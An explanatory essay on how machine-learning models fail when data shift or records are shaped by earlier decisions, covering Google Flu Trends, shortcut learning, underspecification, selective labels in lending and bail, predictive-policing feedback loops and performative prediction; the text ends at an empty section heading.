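Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, an error that lasted too long for a burst of news to explain. Academic critics who examined the record in 2014 suspected changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 the company had begun to suggest additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have produced more flu-related searches from the same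 number of sick people. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the errors. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Google never published its 45 original search terms and outsiders could not rerun the model. If the critics were right, engineers improving the search engine had changed the searches that their colleagues were using to measure flu.

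The critics also thought the original method was likely to pick up coincidences, since it chose among 50 million searches to fit only 1,152 data points. But Cook and colleagues found that the model did as well on the season they held out as on the seasons they used for fitting. That is good evidence against chance matches that vanish the following year, but weak evidence against terms that follow the winter, because a search term like "basketball" would also pass a test on one more winter.

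Importance weighting would not have corrected either estimate, because the link had changed and the same volume of searches now corresponded to a different amount of illness. Google could detect this only by comparing its estimates with the CDC's later figures. Projections from CDC data that were already three weeks old were more accurate than Flu Trends. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, with an average error of 0.23 percentage points against 0.49 for Flu Trends alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Google recalibrated the model for 2013–14. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance.

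### Ink on the skin

Flu Trends was at least tested on later data. More often, developers shuffle one collection of records and set some aside for testing. Kuwajima and colleagues, who worked on automated driving at the car-parts maker Denso, point out that the training and test sets then match by construction, while their relation to the data in operation is unknown or assumed. If the collection contains no carpeted homes, the test set won't contain any either, and a misleading clue that runs through the collection will help the model in testing as well as in training.

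*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that Winkler and others reported in 2019. A model for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in that collection of images, perhaps as well as anything could, since a doctor may have used information that the photograph does not contain. But the model was meant to help with diagnosis before any doctor had marked the lesion.

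Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. The model fits a pattern that works on the records but fails in the situation that matters. The fitting program worked correctly, because using the ink does lower the error on P. Using the ink would also improve the model's score on a held-out set from the same clinics.

Some shortcuts are much harder to see than ink. D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood, and most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel. Patients who need closer watching may have extra tests at other hours. The model can therefore use the time of a test as a sign that staff are worried, whatever the result. That sign may become unreliable at a hospital with a different timetable, or if the same hospital changes its own.

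### Equal scores, different models

In the ink example, the model that scores best on the test set is the wrong one for the clinic. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in a problem they call *underspecification*, which can occur even when the training data do support a good model. Often many different models score equally well on the held-out records, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to another.

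The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, its forecast depended on the value of D the program happened to start from.

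Large neural networks have far more than two undetermined numbers. To find out whether this matters, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. The researchers then gave the copies stress tests, which use images chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way.

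| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the spread in their scores is 24 times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary images hardly helps to predict its score on pixelated ones. But the average score drops from 75.9% to 19.7%, which is much more than the copies differ from one another, so a lucky seed recovers only a little of the loss. Underspecification therefore explains why models that score equally on ordinary images score differently under stress, and only a small part of why they all do so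 much worse.

The differences can still matter in a clinic. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values, this time in the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The evidence is modest, since the new camera supplied only 287 images, but a hospital that bought one of the ten copies could not have told from the test report how well it would work on the new camera.

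Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, a 340-million-parameter model, and fine-tuned them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied on occupational stereotypes far more than others. The correlation between the gender a version associated with each job and the actual share of women in that job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In genetics, 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure did about equally well on British participants, and their ranking on that group only weakly predicted how well they did on other participants (a correlation of 0.135).

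If several models have the same test score and only some use the stereotype, developers can choose one that doesn't without giving up accuracy. To find it, they need a stress test that separates the models, and somebody has to think of that test. A team that has never considered the effect of the camera will not test its model with a new one, just as the designers at Thule did not test for radar echoes from the moon.

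### Changes between real places

Testing a model on artificially corrupted data, such as pixelated images, shows how it can fail but not how often such corruption occurs in practice. Researchers have therefore moved towards studying shifts that occur naturally. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that leading models had already performed significantly worse under shift in vision, language modelling and question answering. Tabular data had received little attention, although credit scoring and much medical prediction usually use it.

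*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 pairs of places, in which a model is trained on records from one place and used in the other. The records come from three real datasets, including one on income. The paper focuses on cases where the link between inputs and outcomes differs between the two places. In these cases, according to the paper, data from the first place may reveal little about the second. The proposed method turns each record into text, uses a language model to convert the text into numbers, and fits a small neural network to those numbers. Developers can add a description of the place to the text to make up for relevant facts missing from the table.

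These experiments do not establish which kind of change is most common in deployed systems. *TAFFY*, from October 2026, cannot establish this either, because it constructs its shifts deliberately. Counting how often the link between inputs and labels changes would require fresh labels from many deployed systems, and developers usually lack them. Without labels, a monitor that checks only a running system's inputs can miss such a change entirely.

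Some links may change because the inputs leave out a relevant fact. In the carpeted homes, the same jolt seemed to mean something new. If the watch also recorded the type of floor, "soft jolt on carpet" and "soft jolt on a hard floor" would be different inputs, and each might mean the same thing everywhere. If so, only the mix of inputs would have changed, which weighting can handle if the training data include some carpets, but the developers would first have to find out that the floor matters.

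## 2015 to 2018: Records shaped by earlier decisions

Records from hospitals, banks and courts often leave out why a doctor, loan officer or judge decided a case as they did. Those decisions also affect the records. Treatment can change whether a patient lives, and after a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The records show what happened under the decisions of the time, which may differ from what would happen under new ones.

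### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested machine learning as a way to decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose fitted numbers are very hard to interpret. A less accurate method produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

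In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained that the rule was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. In his 2017 slides, Caruana adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. But the predictions were meant to help decide whom to admit, and a model that had learned this pattern could have led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

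Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a newer kind of model that people can read. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood urea) + … + a few terms for pairs of facts

Each f is a curve that developers can plot and show to a doctor. The curve for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had in the 1990s. The developers could delete that term or redraw it by hand without changing the rest of the model.

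Test accuracy could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had been through the same system of care. Those with asthma had generally received intensive treatment too, so rating them as low-risk improved a model's score. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On 4,352 held-out patients, the readable model scored 0.857, slightly ahead of a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Correcting the readable model's asthma term would probably have lowered its score.

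The 1990s team knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as retraining it without that input, but they worried more about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but easier to inspect. Its asthma weight was also wrong, but they could change it by hand.

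Their caution looks justified, because the 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to these conditions. Nobody in the 1990s had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease because the rule learner had produced no rules about either.

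Decisions about testing also affected the records. The model predicted a lower risk for patients without a blood urea measurement, probably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks well. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because staff had entered zero for every normal rate.

A readable model makes such patterns visible, but a person still has to recognise which ones are dangerous. Asthma was an easy case because any doctor would object to the rule. Correcting the model also requires outside knowledge. Deleting the asthma term treats asthmatic patients as average, although their untreated risk is much higher. That risk cannot be estimated from the records because so few of these patients went without intensive care, and Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the correct data would be unethical.

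The uncorrected model is still useful for some purposes. Caruana (2022) calls it correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals actually provide. It needs correcting before a doctor uses it to decide what care to give.

### Loans that nobody made

Treatment changed the asthmatic patients' outcomes, but in lending, an earlier decision can prevent the outcome from occurring at all. *The Selective Labels Problem*, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2017, gave this problem its usual name. Labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe and record.

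In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with little credit history apply to a bank for loans, and they all look alike on paper. Loan officers interview them, approve the 200 who seem reliable, and refuse the rest.

| | Applicants | Default rate | Defaults | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 10% | 20 | Yes |
| Refused | 800 | 40%, had they received loans | 320 | No |
| All | 1,000 | 34% | 340 | No |

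The bank then fits a model to its repayment records so it can approve loans without interviews. The model predicts that 10% of applicants with thin files will default. If the bank uses it on everyone who applies, 34% will default.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $200 and a default costs it $800, so lending breaks even at a default rate of 20%. The officers' 200 loans made $20,000. At the model's predicted default rate of 10%, lending to all 1,000 applicants would have an expected profit of $100,000, but the bank would actually lose $140,000.

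In symbols, with x for the thin file:

P(default | x) = P(approved | x) · P(default | x, approved) + P(refused | x) · P(default | x, refused)
= 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34

The records contain everything in this formula except the last factor, the default rate among refused applicants. That rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so from the records alone, the overall default rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The range is 80 percentage points wide because the officers refused 80% of applicants.

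More data of the same kind would not narrow it. With ten times as many applicants, the bank would have 2,000 approved loans and 200 defaults, still a 10% default rate, and no outcomes for the 8,000 people it refused. Testing on held-out loans wouldn't help either, because they also come from approved applicants, so a model that predicts a 10% default rate would look accurate on them.

Importance weighting cannot help, because the approved and refused applicants have identical files. They differ in how they came across at interview, which nobody recorded.

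Outcomes are missing for only one kind of disagreement between a model and the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers approved, repayment records showed whether the borrower had defaulted. But there were no repayment records to check for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved, because they never received a loan.

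### New York's bail judges

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision rests largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, but the records show this only for defendants who were released, since those in jail cannot miss a court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether a model trained on such records could still choose better than the judges. They found that it could, which is the strongest evidence that flawed records can support better decisions than people make.

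The researchers used 758,027 pretrial release decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model used the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that judges had to weigh under New York law. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for short. They could fit the model only to defendants whom judges had released.

To compare the model with the judges, they relied on differences between judges. Some release many more people than others, and cases reach them largely according to who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges in the same court should see similar defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls the resulting method *contraction*. It starts with the people whom lenient judges released, removes those with the highest predicted risk until as many people are in jail as under a stricter judge, and compares the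 failures. With invented numbers:

| For 1,000 similar defendants | Jailed | Released | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 100 | 900 | 150 |
| Stricter judges | 200 | 800 | 120 |
| Lenient judges, plus the model jailing 100 more | 200 | 800 | 105 |

Of the 100 additional people the model would jail, 45 had failed to appear. Their outcomes are known because the lenient judges released them, so the comparison does not require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. The model and the stricter judges each jail 100 more people than the lenient judges did, but the model prevents 45 failures to appear and the stricter judges prevent only 30.

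The study's best-known figures come from a larger simulation that ranked all defendants by predicted risk. In that simulation, the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These figures rest on the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The new ranking releases some people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes are missing, so the researchers had to estimate them from the released defendants.

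One finding uses only observed outcomes. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. Whatever the judges knew about these defendants had not enabled them to identify those who would return.

### What the judges may have known or wanted

Judges see defendants in person and may notice that someone is drunk, or that a mother has come to court and promises to bring her son back. If judges use such information well, the people they jailed were riskier than released people with the same file. The simulation then makes the same error as in the loan example and underestimates how many of them would have failed to appear if released.

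Contraction is the main reply because it uses only recorded outcomes. It still depends on the judges having similar caseloads, and it tests a narrower proposal than the simulation does. In the table's last row, the lenient judges still choose the first 100 people to jail, so contraction tests a model that works alongside them.

Judges can differ in skill as well as in leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example from negligence cases. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall, 59% against 51%, but the more important difference between the two is accuracy. Differences in skill could also distort the bail comparison. If the most lenient judges were unusually good at choosing whom to jail, contraction would count some of their skill as the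 model's, and if they were unusually bad at it, the model would look worse than it is.

A separate objection is that judges may have had other aims. They may be reluctant to jail someone who would lose a job or leave children without a parent, and a judge who releases a risky defendant for such a reason has made no error of prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe all of these aims. They did check some of the likeliest ones, and report that the model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. (The crime figures rest on arrests, an imperfect stand-in for offences.)

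The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested this objection on the New York decisions by asking whether judges' preferences, or information missing from the data, could explain their choices. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a lower bound, so the other judges may make such mistakes too. The estimate makes it hard to attribute all the gains to what judges knew or wanted. Rambachan adds that whether an algorithm would do better overall depends on the goals of the justice system.

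The bail study also simulated decisions made by a rule alone, whereas courts normally give a risk score to a judge, who can ignore it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use such tools, and notes that researchers have widely questioned whether the tools safely reduce detention. The size of the gain from the bail study is therefore uncertain, and the figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are best read as upper estimates.

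Judges also learn from selective outcomes, since a judge who jails a harmless defendant never finds out about the mistake. The objections therefore do not restore confidence in the judges. A fair comparison sets the model's flawed evidence against the flawed evidence people already use. In the bail study, judges disagreed often enough for the researchers to make part of that comparison with recorded outcomes. The invented bank has no such variation, because its officers refused every applicant they distrusted.

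### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most reliable way to learn what would happen under a different decision is to make that decision for a random sample of cases. The bank could lend to 50 of the 800 refused applicants, chosen at random. On average, 20 would default and the bank would lose about $10,000. With so few loans, the estimated default rate would be rough, about 26% to 54% at 95% confidence, but that whole range is above the break-even rate of 20%. This result would have kept the bank from lending to all 1,000 people. The same experiment in medicine could endanger patients, because it would mean sending asthmatic patients home at random.

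A bank can keep the cost down by exploring only as much as it needs to. Slides from IBM Research (2021) express the trade-off as one quantity to maximise:

expected value of the sum over applicants i of: γⁱ · aᵢ · (yᵢ − c)

Here aᵢ is 1 if the bank approves applicant i and 0 if it refuses, yᵢ is 1 if the loan is repaid, and c is the repayment rate at which the bank breaks even, 0.8 in the example. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later applicants less weight. A refusal adds nothing to the sum and provides no information. An approval may lower the sum today but raise it later, because the bank can use what it learns on future applicants. This makes risky approvals worth more early on. Banks more commonly update the model using only accepted applicants, and may then never discover that some of the people they refuse would be good customers. Even limited exploration harms people, however,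 because some borrowers will default on loans that the bank expected them to struggle with, and a court that explored would have to release people whom a judge thought dangerous.

Randomising the advice given to decision-makers avoids some of this, since a person still makes every decision. Ben-Michael and others published a method for such trials in 2025, and D'Amour explains it using loans. Loan officers see a model's recommendation on a randomly chosen set of applications. Because the choice is random, the groups with and without recommendations contain, on average, the same share of people who would repay. Suppose that, per 1,000 applicants, officers without the model approve 200, of whom 20 default, and officers with it approve 300, of whom 45 default. The number of good borrowers who get loans rises from 180 to 255, so the number turned away must fall by 75, even though nobody knows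 how many good borrowers were in either group.

Whether the model helped depends on the cost of each mistake. If ℓ is the cost of refusing a good applicant relative to the cost of approving a bad one, then

change in cost = (1 + ℓ) · (change in share approved who default) − ℓ · (change in share approved)

For the bank, ℓ is $200 / $800 = 0.25, and the result is 1.25 × 0.025 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.00625. The model has made things slightly worse, by about $5,000 per 1,000 applicants. If a wrongful refusal counts as much as a default, ℓ is 1 and the result is −0.05, a clear improvement. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of mistake can hurt different parties, with defaults mostly hurting the lender and wrongful refusals mostly hurting the applicants.

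This trial compares officers who have the model with officers who don't, so it can only set limits on how a model would do alone. With no other information, the gap between the limits is (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases that people refused and the model would approve. If ℓ is 1, the officers' original records show only that the model that approves all 1,000 applicants could make anywhere from 800 fewer mistakes than the officers to 800 more. Combining the two halves of a trial narrows the limits, but a gap usually remains. The method also assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision itself, so a borrower must be equally likely to repay whether or not a model had a part in the approval. It further assumes that the decision about one person doesn't affect another's outcome.

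The cheapest approach is to assume that the records contain every reason for the earlier decisions that also helps predict the outcome. Approved and refused applicants with the same file would then default at the same rate, and the bank's 10% would be correct for everyone. The bank cannot check this assumption against its existing data, and in the example it is false because the records omit officers' impressions from the interviews. Recording those impressions would make the assumption more believable for future loans. But if officers never lend to anyone who makes a bad impression, the records will still not show how often such people repay.

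*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases like these, where the experts all decide the same way and comparing them yields nothing. It proposes filling in the missing labels from the experts' shared decisions, so that the model learns what they seem to know. The bank would treat applicants whom every officer refuses as likely defaulters. This would help if the officers are right about those applicants, but if they share a prejudice, the model will learn the prejudice and the filled-in labels will make it look accurate.

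Another approach is to change what the model predicts. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, recommend estimating the outcome under each available decision, while accounting for what people did in the past. A pneumonia model would give each patient one risk of death with intensive care and another without it. Such predictions should stay useful for longer when practice changes. Otherwise an organisation may rely on what researchers call "zombie predictions", which overstate today's risk because they are based on data from before some helpful measure existed. For example, if a court began sending defendants text messages about their hearings, a model fitted to older records would predict too many absences.

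Predicting risk separately with and without intensive care would have made the gap in the pneumonia records obvious. The developers would have needed records of asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, and would have found few. Those few were probably the mildest cases, so their outcomes would have understated the danger for the rest.

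## 2016 to 2025: Predictions that change the data recorded next

New York's judges and the bank's loan officers decided which outcomes were recorded before anyone trained a model on the records. Once a model is in use, its predictions also influence which outcomes are recorded. Police send a patrol to a street or a lender raises the interest on a loan because of a prediction, somebody records the result, and developers train the next version on that record. If this feedback loop repeats often enough, the records can become very different from the world they are supposed to describe.

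### Two districts and one patrol

Predictive policing uses software to forecast, from past crime records, where the police should send officers. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a patrol finds one incident a day in whichever district it visits. The records happen to start with 12 incidents in district A and 10 in district B. The city has one patrol and sends it each day to the district with the higher count.

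| After | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | A's share of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 10 days | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| 100 days | 112 | 10 | 92% |

Every new entry is true, since an officer found each incident. But the 100 new entries show only where the patrol went, so it is wrong to assume that the count measures how much crime a district has. A test on later records wouldn't reveal the error, because nobody is in district B to record an incident, and a model that predicts tomorrow's incident in district A is therefore right every day.

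### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect using real police records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each square on a map of the city it computes

predicted rate = background rate + sum over earlier recorded crimes of k · e^(−ω · days since the crime)

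Here k is the amount a recorded crime adds at first, and ω sets how fast that amount fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

To judge the records, Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with Oakland's demographic make-up, to estimate the number of drug users in each square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

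They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs about equally. The algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the records. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran it again, assuming that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted squares and elsewhere kept growing. This simulation shows what would follow from such an increase, not whether officers really produce one.

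Critics objected that people don't always take drugs where they live, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that it left out drug crime because officers may enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied to both points in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the loop appears whether or not the survey estimates are right. She also pointed out that the US National Institute of Justice was running a competition to forecast drug crime from police records. Her replies defend the mechanism well, but they don't show that PredPol's customers had the problem. The company's reason for leaving out drug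 crime does amount to accepting her point about the data.

### Drawing balls from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a less extreme rule than always patrolling the district with the higher count. They modelled it with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for the recorded incidents in two districts. Each day they draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A district with 55% of the records therefore has a 55% chance of getting that day's patrol.

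When the two districts have equal crime, each district's share of the records eventually settles at a random level. That level follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 12 and 10, district A's long-run share averages 55%, and it ends up between about 34% and 74% in 95% of such cities. Neither district's share grows to 100%, but nobody could learn from the records alone that the districts have equal crime.

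Even a slight difference in crime rates makes visits concentrate in the area with more crime. Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. If the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, B's expected share of the new balls is 11/21, or 52.4%, which is also its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls in the urn, it gets more visits, and its expected share of new balls rises to 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100%.

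The proof doesn't establish how long the drift takes, and for districts this similar it is extremely slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and grows at its expected rate, it takes roughly 300 billion recorded incidents for B to reach a 90% share. The drift is faster when the districts differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first district, which had 56.7% of the estimated incidents.

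Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the incidents that patrols find. The system keeps an incident from A with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to B, and an incident from B with a probability equal to the share that go to A. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A, and a visit to either district finds crime at the same rate λ. New records from A then arrive at a rate of 0.9 × λ × 0.1 = 0.09λ, and those from B at 0.1 × λ × 0.9 = 0.09λ. The records grow in proportion to crime, and the patrols shift to match. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to PredPol's algorithm this way, its simulated patrols fluctuated around the correct shares, though with a lot of noise.

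The correction is related to importance weighting, and both need some data from everywhere. The correction would not help the city whose counts reached 112 and 10. That city never sends a patrol to B, so the system would discard every incident from A and the counts would stay at 12 and 10.

Real systems also use residents' crime reports, which don't depend on where police patrol. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the urn formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland district, fairly close to the correct figure of 56.7%. But this result assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they do not. They warn that without that assumption, the correction may fail too.

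### Arrests in Los Angeles

The best field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, in which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed arrests during a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the result because they had co-founded PredPol, a predictive policing company. Each day, officers got a map of 20 small target areas drawn by either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random. The officers didn't know which had drawn it.

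The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm and days when they did not. Inside the target areas, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days, but the areas targeted on those days also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the other days.

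The result is evidence against the idea that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. Both methods could still have been biased, and The Markup (2021) notes that the founders claimed only that their software was no worse. The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop because it switched between methods from day to day. Both methods added to the same crime history, so a gradual distortion of that history would have affected both.

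Whether a forecast's feedback loop corrects itself or runs away depends heavily on the type of data. The Los Angeles forecasts targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. If patrols deter thieves, reports fall where the patrols go and the next forecast should shift towards other streets, so the loop corrects itself. At the average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% on days that used the algorithm's forecasts and 3.5% on days that used the analysts', though the trial was too small to establish that the two figures differ. If the software had used arrest data, the doubled arrests in its target areas would have met the urn model's condition for a runaway loop.

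The Markup also examined predictions that PredPol had supplied. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that these were often orders of magnitude more numerous in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. A feedback loop could have caused this disparity in a deployed product, but so could differences in crime or in how readily residents call the police. Research on the long-term effect still relies on invented data. *FairSense* (2025), for example, simulates years of such policing using only computer-generated crimes. The models show convincingly how a feedback loop could run out of control, but there is little evidence of how often this has happened.

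### A forecast that causes half of what it predicts

Predictions can also change outcomes outside policing. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

In ordinary training, the data come from a fixed distribution P. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that appears after someone deploys the model with the adjustable numbers θ. They then define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data it brings about:

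PR(θ) = average of L(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A case z consists of the inputs x and the outcome y. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are scored. Developers rarely know D in advance, so in practice they retrain:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of L(z; θ) over cases drawn from D(θₜ)

Each new model fits the data that the previous one produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

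Suppose a bank makes one forecast θ, the number of defaults per 100 loans, and sets its interest rate accordingly. At the lowest rate 10 borrowers in 100 default, and each default in the forecast raises the actual number by half:

mean outcome = 10 + 0.5θ

The bank first forecasts 0 defaults and observes 10. It retrains, forecasts 10 and observes 15. Its next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. To the bank, customers seem to be defaulting more and the model seems to be catching up. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so checking it against repayment records will not reveal an error. But the interest the bank charged because of its forecast caused half of those defaults.

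The stable forecast isn't the optimal one. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, forecasting a 20% chance of default for every loan has an average squared error of 0.16. Forecasting 0% has an error of only 0.10, because the lower interest reduces defaults to 10%. Retraining would never arrive at the 0% forecast, because a forecast of 10% fits the resulting data better. The optimal forecast benefits borrowers here, but the definition doesn't require that. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated because this pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

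### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. For distributions they use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
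- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the model or a case moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.
- γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. Each unit of movement in θ raises the slope by at least γ, so the loss has one clear lowest point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The bank's squared error, (y − θ)², has slope 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2 and the distance is guaranteed to shrink when ε is below 1. The bank's sensitivity, ε, is 0.5, so the gap to 20 halves each round.

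If each default in the forecast caused 1.5 more, successive forecasts would be 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25 defaults per 100 loans, and the next would exceed 100. A strong response in the opposite direction can make the forecasts alternate instead. Suppose a road would carry 10,000 cars if the forecast were 0, and one driver stayed home for every car in the published forecast. A forecast of 0 would bring 10,000 cars, and a forecast of 10,000 would bring none. Retraining would alternate between these two forecasts forever and never reach 5,000, the forecast that would be correct.

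The theorem guarantees that systems within the limit will settle, but systems outside it may settle too. For each condition they remove, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example that fails without it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that the conditions severely restrict where the guarantee applies, and that without them a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. It instead achieves a form of stability with algorithms whose accumulated loss stays close to that of the best fixed model, and this approach needs no assumption about how people respond.

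The basic theory also assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. That is doubtful for the patrols, because the next draw from the urn depends on every ball already in it.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

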